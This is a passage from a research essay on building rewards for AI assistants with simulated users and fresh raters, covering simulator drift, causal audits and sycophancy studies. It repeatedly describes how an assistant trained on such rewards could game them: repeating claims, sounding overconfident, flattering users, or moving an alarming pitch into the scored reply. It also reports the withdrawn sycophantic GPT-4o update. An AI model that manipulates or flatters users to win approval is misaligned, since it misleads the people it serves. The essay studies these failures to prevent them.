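The score for seeming human comes from GPT-5.4, which read 50 conversations of each kind along with the changing beliefs, so it shows only that the process looks human to another model. Reproducing a particular person is a more direct test, and the two simulators were almost equal on it. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result. Both simulators had smaller errors than a prediction based on another real person with similar starting beliefs, but this is weak evidence, because one person is a noisy guide to another and a simulator that always predicted the average reaction might also do better.

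In a more revealing test, the persuader wrote only that the claim was true, or false, in every message. This repetition moved the ordinary model's beliefs more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, they moved by 89 points after repetition and by less than one point after real arguments. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, repetition came second with the ordinary model and last with the belief network. Nobody tested repetition on people, but it seems unlikely to persuade them better than GPT-5 does. An assistant trained against the ordinary model could therefore learn to repeat itself.

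The network still leaves out much of the delicate state. It represents belief in a claim but not trust in the speaker or a threat to someone's identity. Each topic also needs its own network. This approach might be enough for studying an assistant that misleads people about a policy, but it would be less useful for one that frightens them or makes them dependent.

### Confident wording

An assistant can also influence people just by sounding certain. In an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) gave the same 90 questions to open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how often people and two of the models relied on the answer, averaged over five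 subjects.

| Wording of the answer | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain ("I'm certain it's") | 87% | 43% | 35% |
| Moderate ("I think it's") | 54% | 33% | 22% |
| Unsure ("I'm not sure it's") | 9% | 11% | 0% |

When the assistant's wording changed from unsure to certain, people's reliance on its answers rose by 77 points, while Mistral Small's rose by only 32 and Qwen's by 35. A correction for overconfident wording based on either model would remove less than half of the effect, so the assistant would still gain from sounding surer than it should. In a separate test, the smaller Phi 3.5 mini relied on the answer 77% of the time even when the wording was unsure.

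People also relied on the AI slightly more in mathematics than in law. Mistral Small had the smallest average error in estimating the level of reliance, 22.5 points, but its estimates of the differences between subject areas were off by 8.3 points. Assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of 3.5. Adding varied personas to Phi cut its error in the level of reliance from 38 to 20 points but raised its error on the differences from 10 to 17. The more realistic prompt had a similar effect in Li and Ji's study.

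The comparison is somewhat rough because the original experiment's records don't show which wording went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the assignments. They also didn't test a leading commercial model, which might respond to confidence much more as people do.

### Flattery and friendship

The most favorable evidence comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people from 52 countries talked with four assistants side by side and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment, using a profile the person had written two years earlier. Another model scored every message for traits such as sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

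People tended to prefer responses that were more sycophantic, more specific and longer, and simulated participants' preferences for these traits did not differ significantly. For both real and simulated users, each extra point of sycophancy in the assistant's message, on a ten-point scale, made the user's next message 0.057 points more sycophantic. Simulated users were much more sycophantic overall (3.4 points against 1.2 for real users), but their response to the assistant's sycophancy was about right. Researchers might therefore be able to estimate the effect of flattery with simulated users and subtract it from real users' reactions.

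Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly vary how sycophantic the assistants were, and the simulated users talked about different things, so similar slopes needn't mean similar effects. The simulated participants also predicted individual preferences poorly, picking the person's favorite assistant 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They ranked the first assistant in their prompt best 45% of the time and the last only 7% of the time, so designers would at least have to shuffle the order.

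Simulated users also differed from real users when an assistant behaved like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences or encouraging an emotional connection. Real users became slightly friendlier and somewhat preferred such assistants. Simulated users valued this behavior less and were friendly from the start, whatever the assistant did. Designers who used simulated users to correct real ratings would therefore find that the assistant's friendliness had no effect on the user, and would leave any approval that came from growing attachment in the reward.

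## Causal audits: whether the simulated person stays the same across conditions

Suppose a simulated customer approves of the sales pitch more often than of the honest summary. The customer may prefer pitches, or the simulator may have played a more anxious customer when it read the pitch, in which case the two approval rates belong to different people. Researchers can check for this change without data from real users, because a simulated customer will answer any number of questions about their past.

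### How one customer becomes two

A real participant exists before the experiment starts, so their medical history and temperament are the same whichever message they get. For a simulated participant, the model starts with only a line or two of description and fills in the rest from everything in its context, including the assistant's words.

Lin and colleagues call the resulting change in the simulated person "user drift". In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may reply like a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and like a less active man if the coach speaks more generally. If the man seems happier with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the less active man may just be easier to please.

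In the text the model learned from, coaches presumably use technical terms mostly with athletes, so it is reasonable for the model to treat the terms as good evidence about the listener. They stop being evidence when an experimenter assigns the coach's style at random, but the prompt contains no information about the random assignment.

Write L for the description, X for all of the person's traits, a for the condition and Y for the reaction. An experiment on real people averages the reaction over one population:

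Σ E[Y | a, X, L] × P(X | L), summed over X

A simulator averages over a population that depends on the condition:

Σ E[Y | a, X, L] × P(X | a, L), summed over X

The simulator can predict every kind of person's reaction perfectly and still get the average wrong, because the condition changes the mix of people it simulates. Lin and colleagues point out that this reverses the order of cause and effect, since a message changes who the simulated user was before receiving it.

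In the supplement shop, a customer who has seen the plain opening should be worried with probability 0.2. The honest summary leaves the simulator's estimate at 0.2. But shops tend to send pitches to worried people, so reading the pitch raises the estimate to 0.5. The pitch's correct score is 0.50, below the summary's 0.58, but this drift raises it to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

The ranking flips once the worry that the simulator infers from the pitch passes 0.36. Designers who trained on these scores would teach the assistant to pitch, and their estimate would fail the independence test. Drift can also make the pitch's score too low, if the simulator infers from the pitch that the customer is skeptical.

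Some changes in a simulated customer are realistic reactions rather than drift. An alarming message worries real customers, and a good simulator should reproduce that. But it shouldn't give the customer a lifelong fear of illness, which no message could have caused. Both changes raise the customer's worry, so a simulator can produce a realistic level of worry partly by changing who the customer is.

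### Prices that change the past

The idea of a causal audit goes back to marketing research. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a grocery shopper considering 40 products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price. When they raised the current price, the price the shopper reported paying last time also rose, as did the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired.

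This distorted the simulated purchases. About 1,000 people in the United States who answered similar questions bought less as prices rose. The simulated shoppers' purchases rose with the price at first and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

They trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. A prompt that gives a price of $8 could be read as a question about what shoppers do when a researcher sets the price to $8, or about what shoppers do where the product happens to cost $8. These questions have different correct answers, so no model, however capable, can answer both correctly from the same prompt.

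They address this by telling the model about the experiment, including that the price was random and its range. This made predicted purchase rates more accurate for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 0.53 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is still large. After training on people's answers about other types of product, the error was 0.13 without the explanation and 0.11 with it.

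The explanation helped much more when the training data also contained irrelevant records of Amazon purchases. With those records included, the error was 0.23 for a model trained and tested without the explanation and 0.12 for one trained and tested with it.

The new prompt also changed the model's role, from a customer to an expert who predicts customers. Chen and colleagues found that a similar switch made all eight of their models harder to persuade, so the role may account for part of the gain. Still, the shop's designers could easily tell a simulator that the shop chooses at random who gets the pitch, which would probably help.

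Drift doesn't invalidate every simulated experiment. Gui and Toubia cite work by Hewitt and colleagues, who compared the effects GPT-4 predicted with the actual effects across 70 US studies. The correlation was 0.85, although the predicted effects were too large.

### Questions about what the assistant can't have changed

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues use negative control outcomes, a method from epidemiology. Suppose people who take a vitamin have fewer heart attacks, but also fewer car accidents. The vitamin can't plausibly prevent accidents, so these people were probably more careful to begin with, and that may also explain why they have fewer heart attacks.

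To audit a simulator, researchers run both conditions and then ask the simulated user about things the assistant's words can't have changed. The answers must also depend on the traits that might drift. Researchers ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer doesn't influence another.

Lin and colleagues measure the difference with the total variation distance. For each possible answer, they take the gap between its frequencies in the two conditions, then add up the gaps and halve the total. The result is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both conditions and 1 if no answer appears in both. If 50% of simulated customers who read the pitch and 20% of those who read the summary say they were already worried when they arrived, the distance is 0.3.

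Chance alone pushes this measure above zero. If a simulated user answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" half the time in both conditions, 30 trials per condition give an average distance of about 0.10, and five trials about 0.25. Researchers can find this baseline by comparing two batches of trials from the same condition.

In one experiment, models played survey respondents described only by age and sex. They received a statement that either border security should be a top concern or enforcement should be a lower priority, then answered a question about how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. The control questions covered citizenship, race, party, ideology and five other political issues.

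In two others, the simulated user asked a chatbot to recommend a book or a film. The chatbot praised or criticized one title for several turns, and the user then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Most models simulated 100 personas with 30 trials each, while Gemini 3 Flash simulated only 10 with five trials each.

The control answers differed substantially between conditions for most models. In the survey, the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, drifted particularly far. But with films, it and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted. In a separate check, these two models were the worst at remembering their persona after a conversation about a book.

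A simulator can therefore do well on the drift test by ignoring much of what it reads. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models may drift more, because they are better at inferring who would be having a given conversation. Designers also need to test whether the simulator's reactions change when they should.

Some of the control questions are debatable. A real person who has just read an argument for border security might well give terrorism a higher priority because the argument influenced them. Questions about race and citizenship are safer, but they may have little to do with the traits that drift. In the book experiment, some models' answers about demographics barely differed across conditions, yet the estimated effect of the chatbot's praise changed as Lin and colleagues described the users more fully. For the supplement shop, a better question would be whether a doctor has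 ever diagnosed the customer with a deficiency.

An audit needs to check more than the trait that researchers meant to change. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes how changing a simulated user's appetite for risk can also change their choice of phone-case color. According to the paper, incidental cues can affect the estimates even when the user's report of the intended trait looks right.

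### Describing the person more fully

An obvious fix is to make the persona more detailed, so the model has less to fill in. Lin and colleagues run both conditions, ask the simulated user about traits the persona doesn't mention, and pick one set of answers at random from all the trials. They add these answers to the persona and rerun both conditions from the start. They repeat this with more traits until the control answers are similar enough.

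In the survey, adding details to the persona eventually reduced drift, but for several models drift first increased as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. It fell when they added religion, and fell further when they added questions closer to the topic, such as whether US borders are secure. In ordinary statistics too, adjusting for only some of the relevant differences can increase bias. Persona prompts often consist of these generic demographics, so a more detailed persona can make a simulated experiment worse.

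Drift clearly fell for Gemma 4 31B with both books and films but hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects shifted in the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted them. But Lin and colleagues had no human results to compare them with, so the estimates may have settled on wrong values.

Extra detail in the prompt can also distort the simulated reaction. When Gui and Toubia added a competitor's price to the prompt for Coca-Cola, simulated shoppers bought it only if it cost no more than the competing product, whereas real shoppers often don't check the other price. In another test, as they expanded the description of the simulated person from 14 demographic traits to 30 traits, including personality and attitudes to risk, the error fell at first and then rose, probably because the model gave too much weight to whatever the prompt mentioned. If a prompt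 calls a customer "slightly worried", the model may likewise give too much weight to the worry.

Lin and colleagues draw the added traits equally from both conditions, to imitate an experiment that gives each message to half the participants. This creates a further problem for a path-specific reward. In the shop example, customers are worried with probability 0.5 after the pitch and 0.2 after the summary, so both replies would be tested on customers who are worried with probability 0.35.

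| Where the simulated customer's worry comes from | Pitch | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator infers it from each reply | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Designers draw it equally from both conditions | 0.575 | 0.565 |
| Designers draw it after the plain opening, before any reply | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Drawing from both conditions removes the difference between the customers, but the pitch still scores slightly higher because it affected how worried all the customers are. Designers should instead fix the customer's traits and mood after the default assistant's turns, before the simulator sees the reply to be scored.

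### Labels that contain the future

A simulator can also learn during training to change the simulated person. In their recommender example, Tennenholtz and colleagues call this error look-ahead bias, because a label for how the conversation ended contains information about replies the assistant hadn't yet given when the user wrote.

They also derive the size of the error. For a given label, each turn multiplies the simulated frequency of a conversation by this ratio:

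P(label | conversation before the assistant's reply) ÷ P(label | conversation including the reply)

If the assistant's reply doesn't affect the label, the ratio is 1 and causes no distortion. In the recommender example, the simulator predicts 50% success instead of the true 80%, so the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and the simulator produces successful sales of the better item at 62.5% of their true rate.

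The errors compound over a long conversation. In principle, evaluators could correct for them by giving more weight to simulated conversations that are too rare and less to those that are too common. But Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the mismatch at each turn has a variance of at least η, the variance of these weights after T turns is at least (1 + η)^T − 1. In their small example, η is 0.125. If every turn had this much mismatch, the variance would be at least 1.0 after six turns and 9.5 after 20, and a few conversations would dominate the average. A bigger model wouldn't solve this problem, because the result holds even for a simulator that has learned the training data perfectly.

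Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three repairs. The first is to fix the user's traits in advance. The second is to update the user's state at each turn by having the simulator write down the user's current mood, mental effort and intention before it writes each message. The third is to show the simulator the assistant's instructions so that it can learn how users behave with different assistants.

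On WildChat conversations, updating the state at each turn mostly corrected the length but did little for the content.

| | Real users | Simulator with a summary of the whole conversation | Simulator with a state updated at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 4.3 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Conversations with highly detailed requests | 11.5% | 24.5% | 21.1% |
| Conversations in which users refine a request step by step | 48.4% | 28.7% | 30.2% |
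| Conversations that leave the task unresolved | 85.4% | 83.2% | 76.8% |

Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that their method resolves the distortions, but these figures support that only for length.

Results were better in a test on shopping for shoes, where simulators talked to four assistants that weren't used in their training. With an extremely terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per message. The standard simulator wrote 25.4, the one with an updated state wrote 14.1, and one that was also given the assistant's instructions wrote 11.8. Negative sentiment followed the same pattern, appearing in 11.9% of conversations for real users and in 26.8%, 18.2% and 12.2% for the three simulators, in the same order.

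Showing the simulator the assistant's instructions could be risky when the simulator's ratings serve as the reward. Training changes the assistant's behavior but not its instructions, so the simulator might keep treating the assistant as the honest one the instructions describe.

Training on chat logs may reduce drift because, under this theory's assumptions, the assistant chooses its replies using only the conversation so far. Its replies therefore can't reveal anything about the user that isn't already in the transcript. A human coach, by contrast, can see that a client is an athlete, so the coach's words can reveal something new about the client. The protection is incomplete, because simulators usually start from models trained on other text, and many assistants now remember earlier conversations that the log may not include.

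### Fixed traits and a changing mood

Tennenholtz and colleagues also combine fixed traits with a state that changes during the conversation. Before the conversation, researchers set a starting mood and a profile of how the user reacts, such as losing patience quickly. At each turn, one part of the simulator updates the mood, and another writes the user's message based on the mood and the conversation.

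They tested this with 500 simulated conversations for each of the four new shoe-shopping assistants, and measured how often the user became frustrated.

| Assistant | Real users | Simulator labeled "ends frustrated" | Average profile | Impatient profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Extremely terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
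| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The simulator labeled "ends frustrated" makes all four assistants look equally bad. With the average profile, frustration stays within five points of the real rate, and the two assistants that frustrated real users most are also the two worst in simulation. This is only modest evidence of effect fidelity, because real users' frustration rates differ between assistants by about five points at most, and each rate has a margin of error of three or four points. The impatient profile separates the assistants much more clearly, but this result can't be checked because there are no figures for impatient real users.

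Designers could use this simulator for a path-specific reward as they could Moore and colleagues' belief network, by saving the mood the default assistant leaves the user in. Unlike the network, the simulator could cover moods such as worry and wouldn't have to be rebuilt for each topic.

But the part that writes the response still reads the conversation, so it may infer worry from the pitch and override the saved mood. Designers could detect this by asking the customer after each reply whether they were worried when they arrived.

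### The same random draws in both conditions

A simulated customer given the same persona and prompt twice may answer differently because the random draws differ. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) holds this randomness fixed. At each step, the method adds a random number to the logarithm of each candidate word's probability and picks the word with the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so the method picks each word with the probability the model assigned it. To generate a counterfactual, the researchers change part of the text and reuse the same random numbers for the rest.

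This keeps the new text close to the original where possible. Suppose the model gave word A a probability of 0.6 and word B a probability of 0.4, and picked A. If the change raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the rerun must pick A again. Ordinary sampling would pick B 30% of the time.

But shared random numbers don't prevent drift. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra, who reaches a magical island, grasps at its gold and ends up alone. They changed the name to Maeve and reused the random numbers. The story began the same way, but Maeve used the island's wish to bring back her lost love.

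*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* gives a similar example, in which a model's short biography of an Egyptian weightlifter became one of a squash player when a version trained to follow instructions regenerated it with the same inferred randomness. Small differences build up quickly because each word affects the next.

In the shop, suppose the simulator records whether the customer is worried after reading the reply, and the probability of worry is 0.2 for the summary and 0.5 for the pitch. With shared random numbers, 20% of customers are worried in both cases, 50% are calm in both, and 30% become worried only because the pitch replaced the summary. Designers can see which customers changed, but the pitch still scores 0.65. Shared randomness is more useful once designers have fixed the traits and mood, because it then removes chance differences between the two runs.

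One experiment by Chatzi and colleagues comes close to a path-specific calculation. They had models write census records for fictional people, then changed a person's sex. In one version, the model rewrote everything that followed, including occupation and income. In the other, the researchers kept the occupation and other intermediate details, and the model rewrote only income and what came after it. This isolates the effect of sex on income that doesn't run through those details, much as a path-specific reward excludes approval that runs through worry.

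Reusing random numbers can also preserve the number of the chosen option rather than its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text adventure in which a player meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene, option 2 is to face a lion. Sharing random numbers between the scenes makes the player more likely to pick option 2 again, although a cautious player would avoid the lion.

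Pona and colleagues therefore carry over the meaning of the choice, such as caution, instead of the words. In one test, they altered GPT-2 XL so that it wrote biographies as if the subjects were women instead of men. The subject's most likely profession changed in 40% of cases when they carried over the random numbers, and in 4% when they carried over the profession.

Someone has to choose which meaning to carry over, and a bad choice could hide manipulation. If the shop's designers carried over "approves of the pitch", a frightened customer's approval would make the calm version of that customer more likely to approve too. Carrying over "careful with money" would be easier to defend, because a shop's message is unlikely to change how careful a customer is.

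Even an exact counterfactual for the simulator may be wrong for a person, and Chatzi and colleagues warn that their counterfactuals may not match people's shared causal model of the world. A real customer has the same temperament and medical history after either opening, but a simulator's random numbers represent neither. The same number that makes one simulated customer anxious after the plain opening may only change another's greeting after the alarming one.

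## Rating experiments: people who did not take part in the conversation

A human rater stays the same person whichever reply they read. If the supplement shop randomly shows some raters the sales pitch and others the honest summary, both groups will contain a similar mix of anxious and calm people. With a simulator that drifts, the mix may differ between the groups, because the simulated person can change depending on the reply.

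A fresh rater differs from the customer in three ways: they weren't influenced by the assistant earlier in the conversation, they don't know what the customer told it, and they are a different person, with a different temperament and less to lose from bad advice. Designers want only the first difference. If they simply compare customers' ratings with fresh raters' ratings, the gap reflects all three, so they can't treat it as a measure of manipulation.

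### Good advice that looks bad

Suppose a customer's first message says that a doctor has diagnosed them with a magnesium deficiency. When calm, this customer would approve of the pitch with probability 0.9 and of the summary, which covers the evidence for people in general, with probability 0.3. A fresh rater who sees only the reply doesn't know about the diagnosis, so they react like the shop's usual calm customer.

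| Who rates the reply | Pitch | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| The customer with the diagnosis, when calm | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A fresh rater who sees only the reply | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Nobody has manipulated this customer, and the pitch is good advice for them. Training on the fresh rater's approval would still teach the assistant to give the customer the summary.

*Context Does Matter* tested how much context raters need. The researchers took replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They showed crowd workers the replies with none, part or all of the earlier conversation, or with only a short substitute such as the user's original request. The table shows how well the workers agreed with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa.

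| What the raters saw of the earlier conversation | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The usefulness column is less informative for a path-specific reward, because the raters who scored usefulness also saw the user's next message, which the reply had influenced. A reward design that showed raters this message would therefore fail the independence test.

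When raters lack context, the direction of their error depends on what they don't know. Raters without context called more of the replies relevant, probably because they didn't know of any reason to object. A film rater, for example, may not know that the user has already seen the film. In the shop, the rater was too harsh on the pitch because they didn't know about the diagnosis, which was a reason to accept it.

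Raters can also agree on a wrong answer, so agreement doesn't show that their ratings are accurate. The researchers had no ratings from the people who had asked for a film, so they couldn't check which condition's ratings came closest to those users' own opinions.

More recent studies of missing context test real assistants but use language models as raters. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer general questions about health and money. A judge model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with or without a profile of the person asking. For highly vulnerable people, the typical score was 5 without the profile and 3 with it. Including as many as five facts about the person in the question, so that the assistant could adapt its answer, didn't fully close the gap.

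Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found the same problem in real conversations. ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their chat histories, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the health advice in 5,657 conversations twice. The first scoring used up to five preceding turns of the same conversation, and the second added a profile compiled from what the user had revealed in earlier conversations.

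About a quarter of the conversations that looked low-risk without the profile looked high-risk with it. The change was largest for fitness advice, which may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone recovering from surgery. Between 6% and 10% of the high-risk conversations became low-risk, typically because the profile showed that the assumed danger didn't apply to the user. These cases are closer to that of the customer with the diagnosis, whose rater also undervalues good advice.

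A judge model may check more strictly for danger when its input mentions someone's illness, and rating safety is different from rating approval. But in its first pass the judge already had more of the conversation than a fresh rater sees, and the relevant fact was still often missing.

### Facts the assistant can't have changed

Raters therefore need some context, but showing them the conversation may also expose them to the assistant's influence. The customer's first message avoids this problem because the assistant hadn't yet said anything. If the shop shows raters the line about the diagnosis, they can recognize the pitch as good advice without seeing the alarming message that followed.

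In the film study, raters who saw only the user's request agreed at least as well as those who read everything. This is encouraging, but the researchers' software looked for the request in the user's first three messages, so some requests may have come after the recommender had spoken.

A summary of the whole conversation is riskier. If it describes the customer as worried about hidden deficiencies, it exposes raters to a worry that the assistant may have caused. The film raters, by contrast, complained that GPT-4's summaries left out the user's emotions. For a path-specific reward, leaving out emotions removes fear that the assistant caused, but it also removes any fear the customer had before the conversation, which the counterfactual user should still have.

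Profiles from earlier conversations need similar care. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's profiles include chronic conditions, finances and the user's mental state. A chatbot may have caused some of the anxiety a user described last month, though it can't have caused a diagnosis made ten years ago. Designers could restrict the profile to facts the chatbot can't plausibly have changed, the same kind that Lin and colleagues ask about to detect drift.

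Some useful facts come up only because the assistant asked. If the customer mentions the diagnosis in their fifth message, raters should know about it, because the customer would still have had the deficiency if they had talked to the default assistant. Giving raters only that fact would be safer than showing them the customer's message, which might also say how frightened the customer now feels. Even this fails for more subjective facts such as tiredness, which people may notice only after being told it is a symptom.

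### Participants and readers

Showing raters the entire conversation solves the problem of missing context. They are no longer fresh raters in the strict sense, but comparing their ratings with the participants' shows how else an outsider's ratings differ.

In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) started with 1,920 conversations between crowd workers and four chatbots that predate today's assistants. Each worker had acted out an emotional situation and then rated the chatbot. New workers then read the conversations and answered the same questions.

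The readers barely agreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for overall quality. For individual conversations, readers' ratings correlated with participants' at 0.32, while GPT-4's correlated at 0.58. When ratings were averaged over many conversations, the readers' correlation rose to 0.97.

Noise in the readers' ratings may explain much of the low correlation. If 0.11 is roughly the reliability of one reader, the average of three readers' ratings could correlate with participants' ratings at about 0.52 at most, even if readers as a group saw exactly what participants saw. More readers per conversation would raise that limit.

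But noise probably doesn't explain everything. Participants' ratings depended on which chatbot they had used and on whether their situation was happy or unhappy. In readers' ratings, the test statistic for the chatbot was a third as large, while the one for the situation was a fiftieth as large and no longer significant. Random disagreement should have weakened both by a similar proportion. Readers seem to have missed something about how the chatbots seemed to people in different moods, which matters for a reward that depends on the user's mood.

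A more recent study suggests how many readers designers would need. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had 117 crowd workers rate 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities, as if they were the person looking for a film. The conversations were again between people, and the researchers didn't have the participants' own ratings.

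| Quality | Reliability of one reader | Reliability of about five readers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

By the same formula, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take 21 readers per conversation for satisfaction and 66 for humanness. These figures adjust for some readers being stricter than others. Without that adjustment, reliability was zero for nearly every quality, so the shop should have each rater compare both replies rather than give the pitch to one person and the summary to another.

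Müller and colleagues also found that readers' ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system rose and fell together, as if readers had formed one general impression and used it for every question. Adding more readers wouldn't fix this. Designers who count trust as part of the delicate state and satisfaction as the reward need to tell the two apart, and readers may not be able to help with that.

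In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2023), participants played someone in a heated Reddit thread while a moderator bot tried to make them more cooperative and respectful. Participants rated how well the bot had done this, and then four other people read each transcript and rated the bot's influence.

For the bots that used GPT-4, readers saw significantly less influence than participants reported. Readers and participants gave similar ratings for how fair and specific the bot's comments were. Participants may have overstated how much they changed, especially because they were playing a role, but Cho and colleagues conclude that people's messages don't show how much influence they felt.

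Outsiders also have trouble recognizing emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), annotators labeled the emotions in people's posts, and their agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45. Language models did better than human annotators on most emotions.

These results are a bigger problem for relabeled histories than for fresh raters. A fresh rater judges only the assistant's reply, which readers seem reasonably good at. Someone labeling each customer in a log as worried or calm has to judge the customer, and would probably miss some of the worry.

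### Less at stake

A paid rater will never take the tablets or pay for them. In *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) argue that paid users tolerate errors that people with a real need would not, because they earn the same whether or not the system helps them. In their example, two users ask a restaurant search system for Eritrean food, and the system asks each to confirm that they want any kind of food. The paid user says yes, while the real user objects and explains that Eritrean food is similar to Ethiopian.

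In the shop, a paid rater might approve of a pleasant pitch without wondering whether the tablets are worth the price. Outsiders can also be stricter than users. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), an expert gave low ratings to 56% of conversations from the Alexa Prize, a chatbot competition, while the users gave low ratings to 40%. Being equally strict about every reply would do no harm, because training depends on which reply scores higher. But the expert and the users often disagreed about the same conversation.

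The shop could reduce the difference in stakes by recruiting raters from its own visitors before they talk to the assistant. These raters would have money to spend and perhaps a deficiency to treat, but they would still be judging advice meant for somebody else.

### Who objects to flattery

Fresh raters are useful only if they object to manipulative replies that influenced users approve of. Users and outsiders disagreed about the GPT-4o update that was later withdrawn. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of responses and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model, and the automated tests looked good too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, though they didn't explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy.

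OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It has since committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns, even when the metrics are good. According to the company's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

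The case supports asking people with other aims and expertise, but it is weak evidence for asking people who haven't seen the conversation. The expert testers weren't fresh raters, because they had talked with the model themselves. Unlike the users, they knew the company's standards for the model's behavior and weren't looking for comfort or advice. We also don't know that the conversations had changed the users in the test, who may have liked flattery from the first message.

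Ordinary readers can recognize flattery too. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which 877 people read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and rated the chatbot. In the two later studies, the chatbot had instructions either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them, and readers rated the flattering version as more sycophantic. Readers tended to think poorly of chatbots that seemed eager to please, but well of ones that seemed excited about the conversation. An assistant trained on such ratings might therefore replace fawning with constant enthusiasm.

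People who talk with sycophantic assistants don't simply prefer more flattery either. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which they used to discuss political questions or get feedback on emails.

| Version | Accuracy when a user keeps pushing a wrong answer | How users rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the other versions |
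| No special instructions | 59.6% | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

(A mildly sycophantic version also got ratings similar to those of the version without instructions.)

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that making a chatbot more sycophantic can make people like it less. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money, in some cases after talking with a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the participant was inclined to do. When the researchers increased this gap to 59 points, participants found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

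Both results are consistent with many users liking roughly as much agreement as assistants already provide. If so, training on their approval might preserve the existing sycophancy without making it steadily worse. But averages can hide large differences between people. In the posts that *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines, some users wrote that constant validation isolates people from their friends, while others valued ChatGPT for therapeutic support.

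Neither experiment shows why users preferred a more agreeable assistant to an accurate one. The conversation may have influenced them, or the accurate version may just have been less pleasant. Fresh raters, who see only a single reply, could help distinguish these explanations. If they also find the accurate version disrespectful, its low ratings are probably due more to its tone than to influence from earlier turns.

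### A reply that sways the rater too

A reply that contains both the alarm and the pitch can still sway a fresh rater. In the shop example, such a reply has a path-specific score of only 0.50, but it would get 80% approval from fresh raters, compared with 58% for the honest summary. The assistant could get this higher approval just by moving its manipulation from the opening into the reply.

The people who compared product descriptions in El and Zou's experiment were in effect fresh raters, and they somewhat preferred the version trained to persuade. That version may have been better written, and a single approval rate isn't enough to distinguish the effect of good writing from the effect of pressure.

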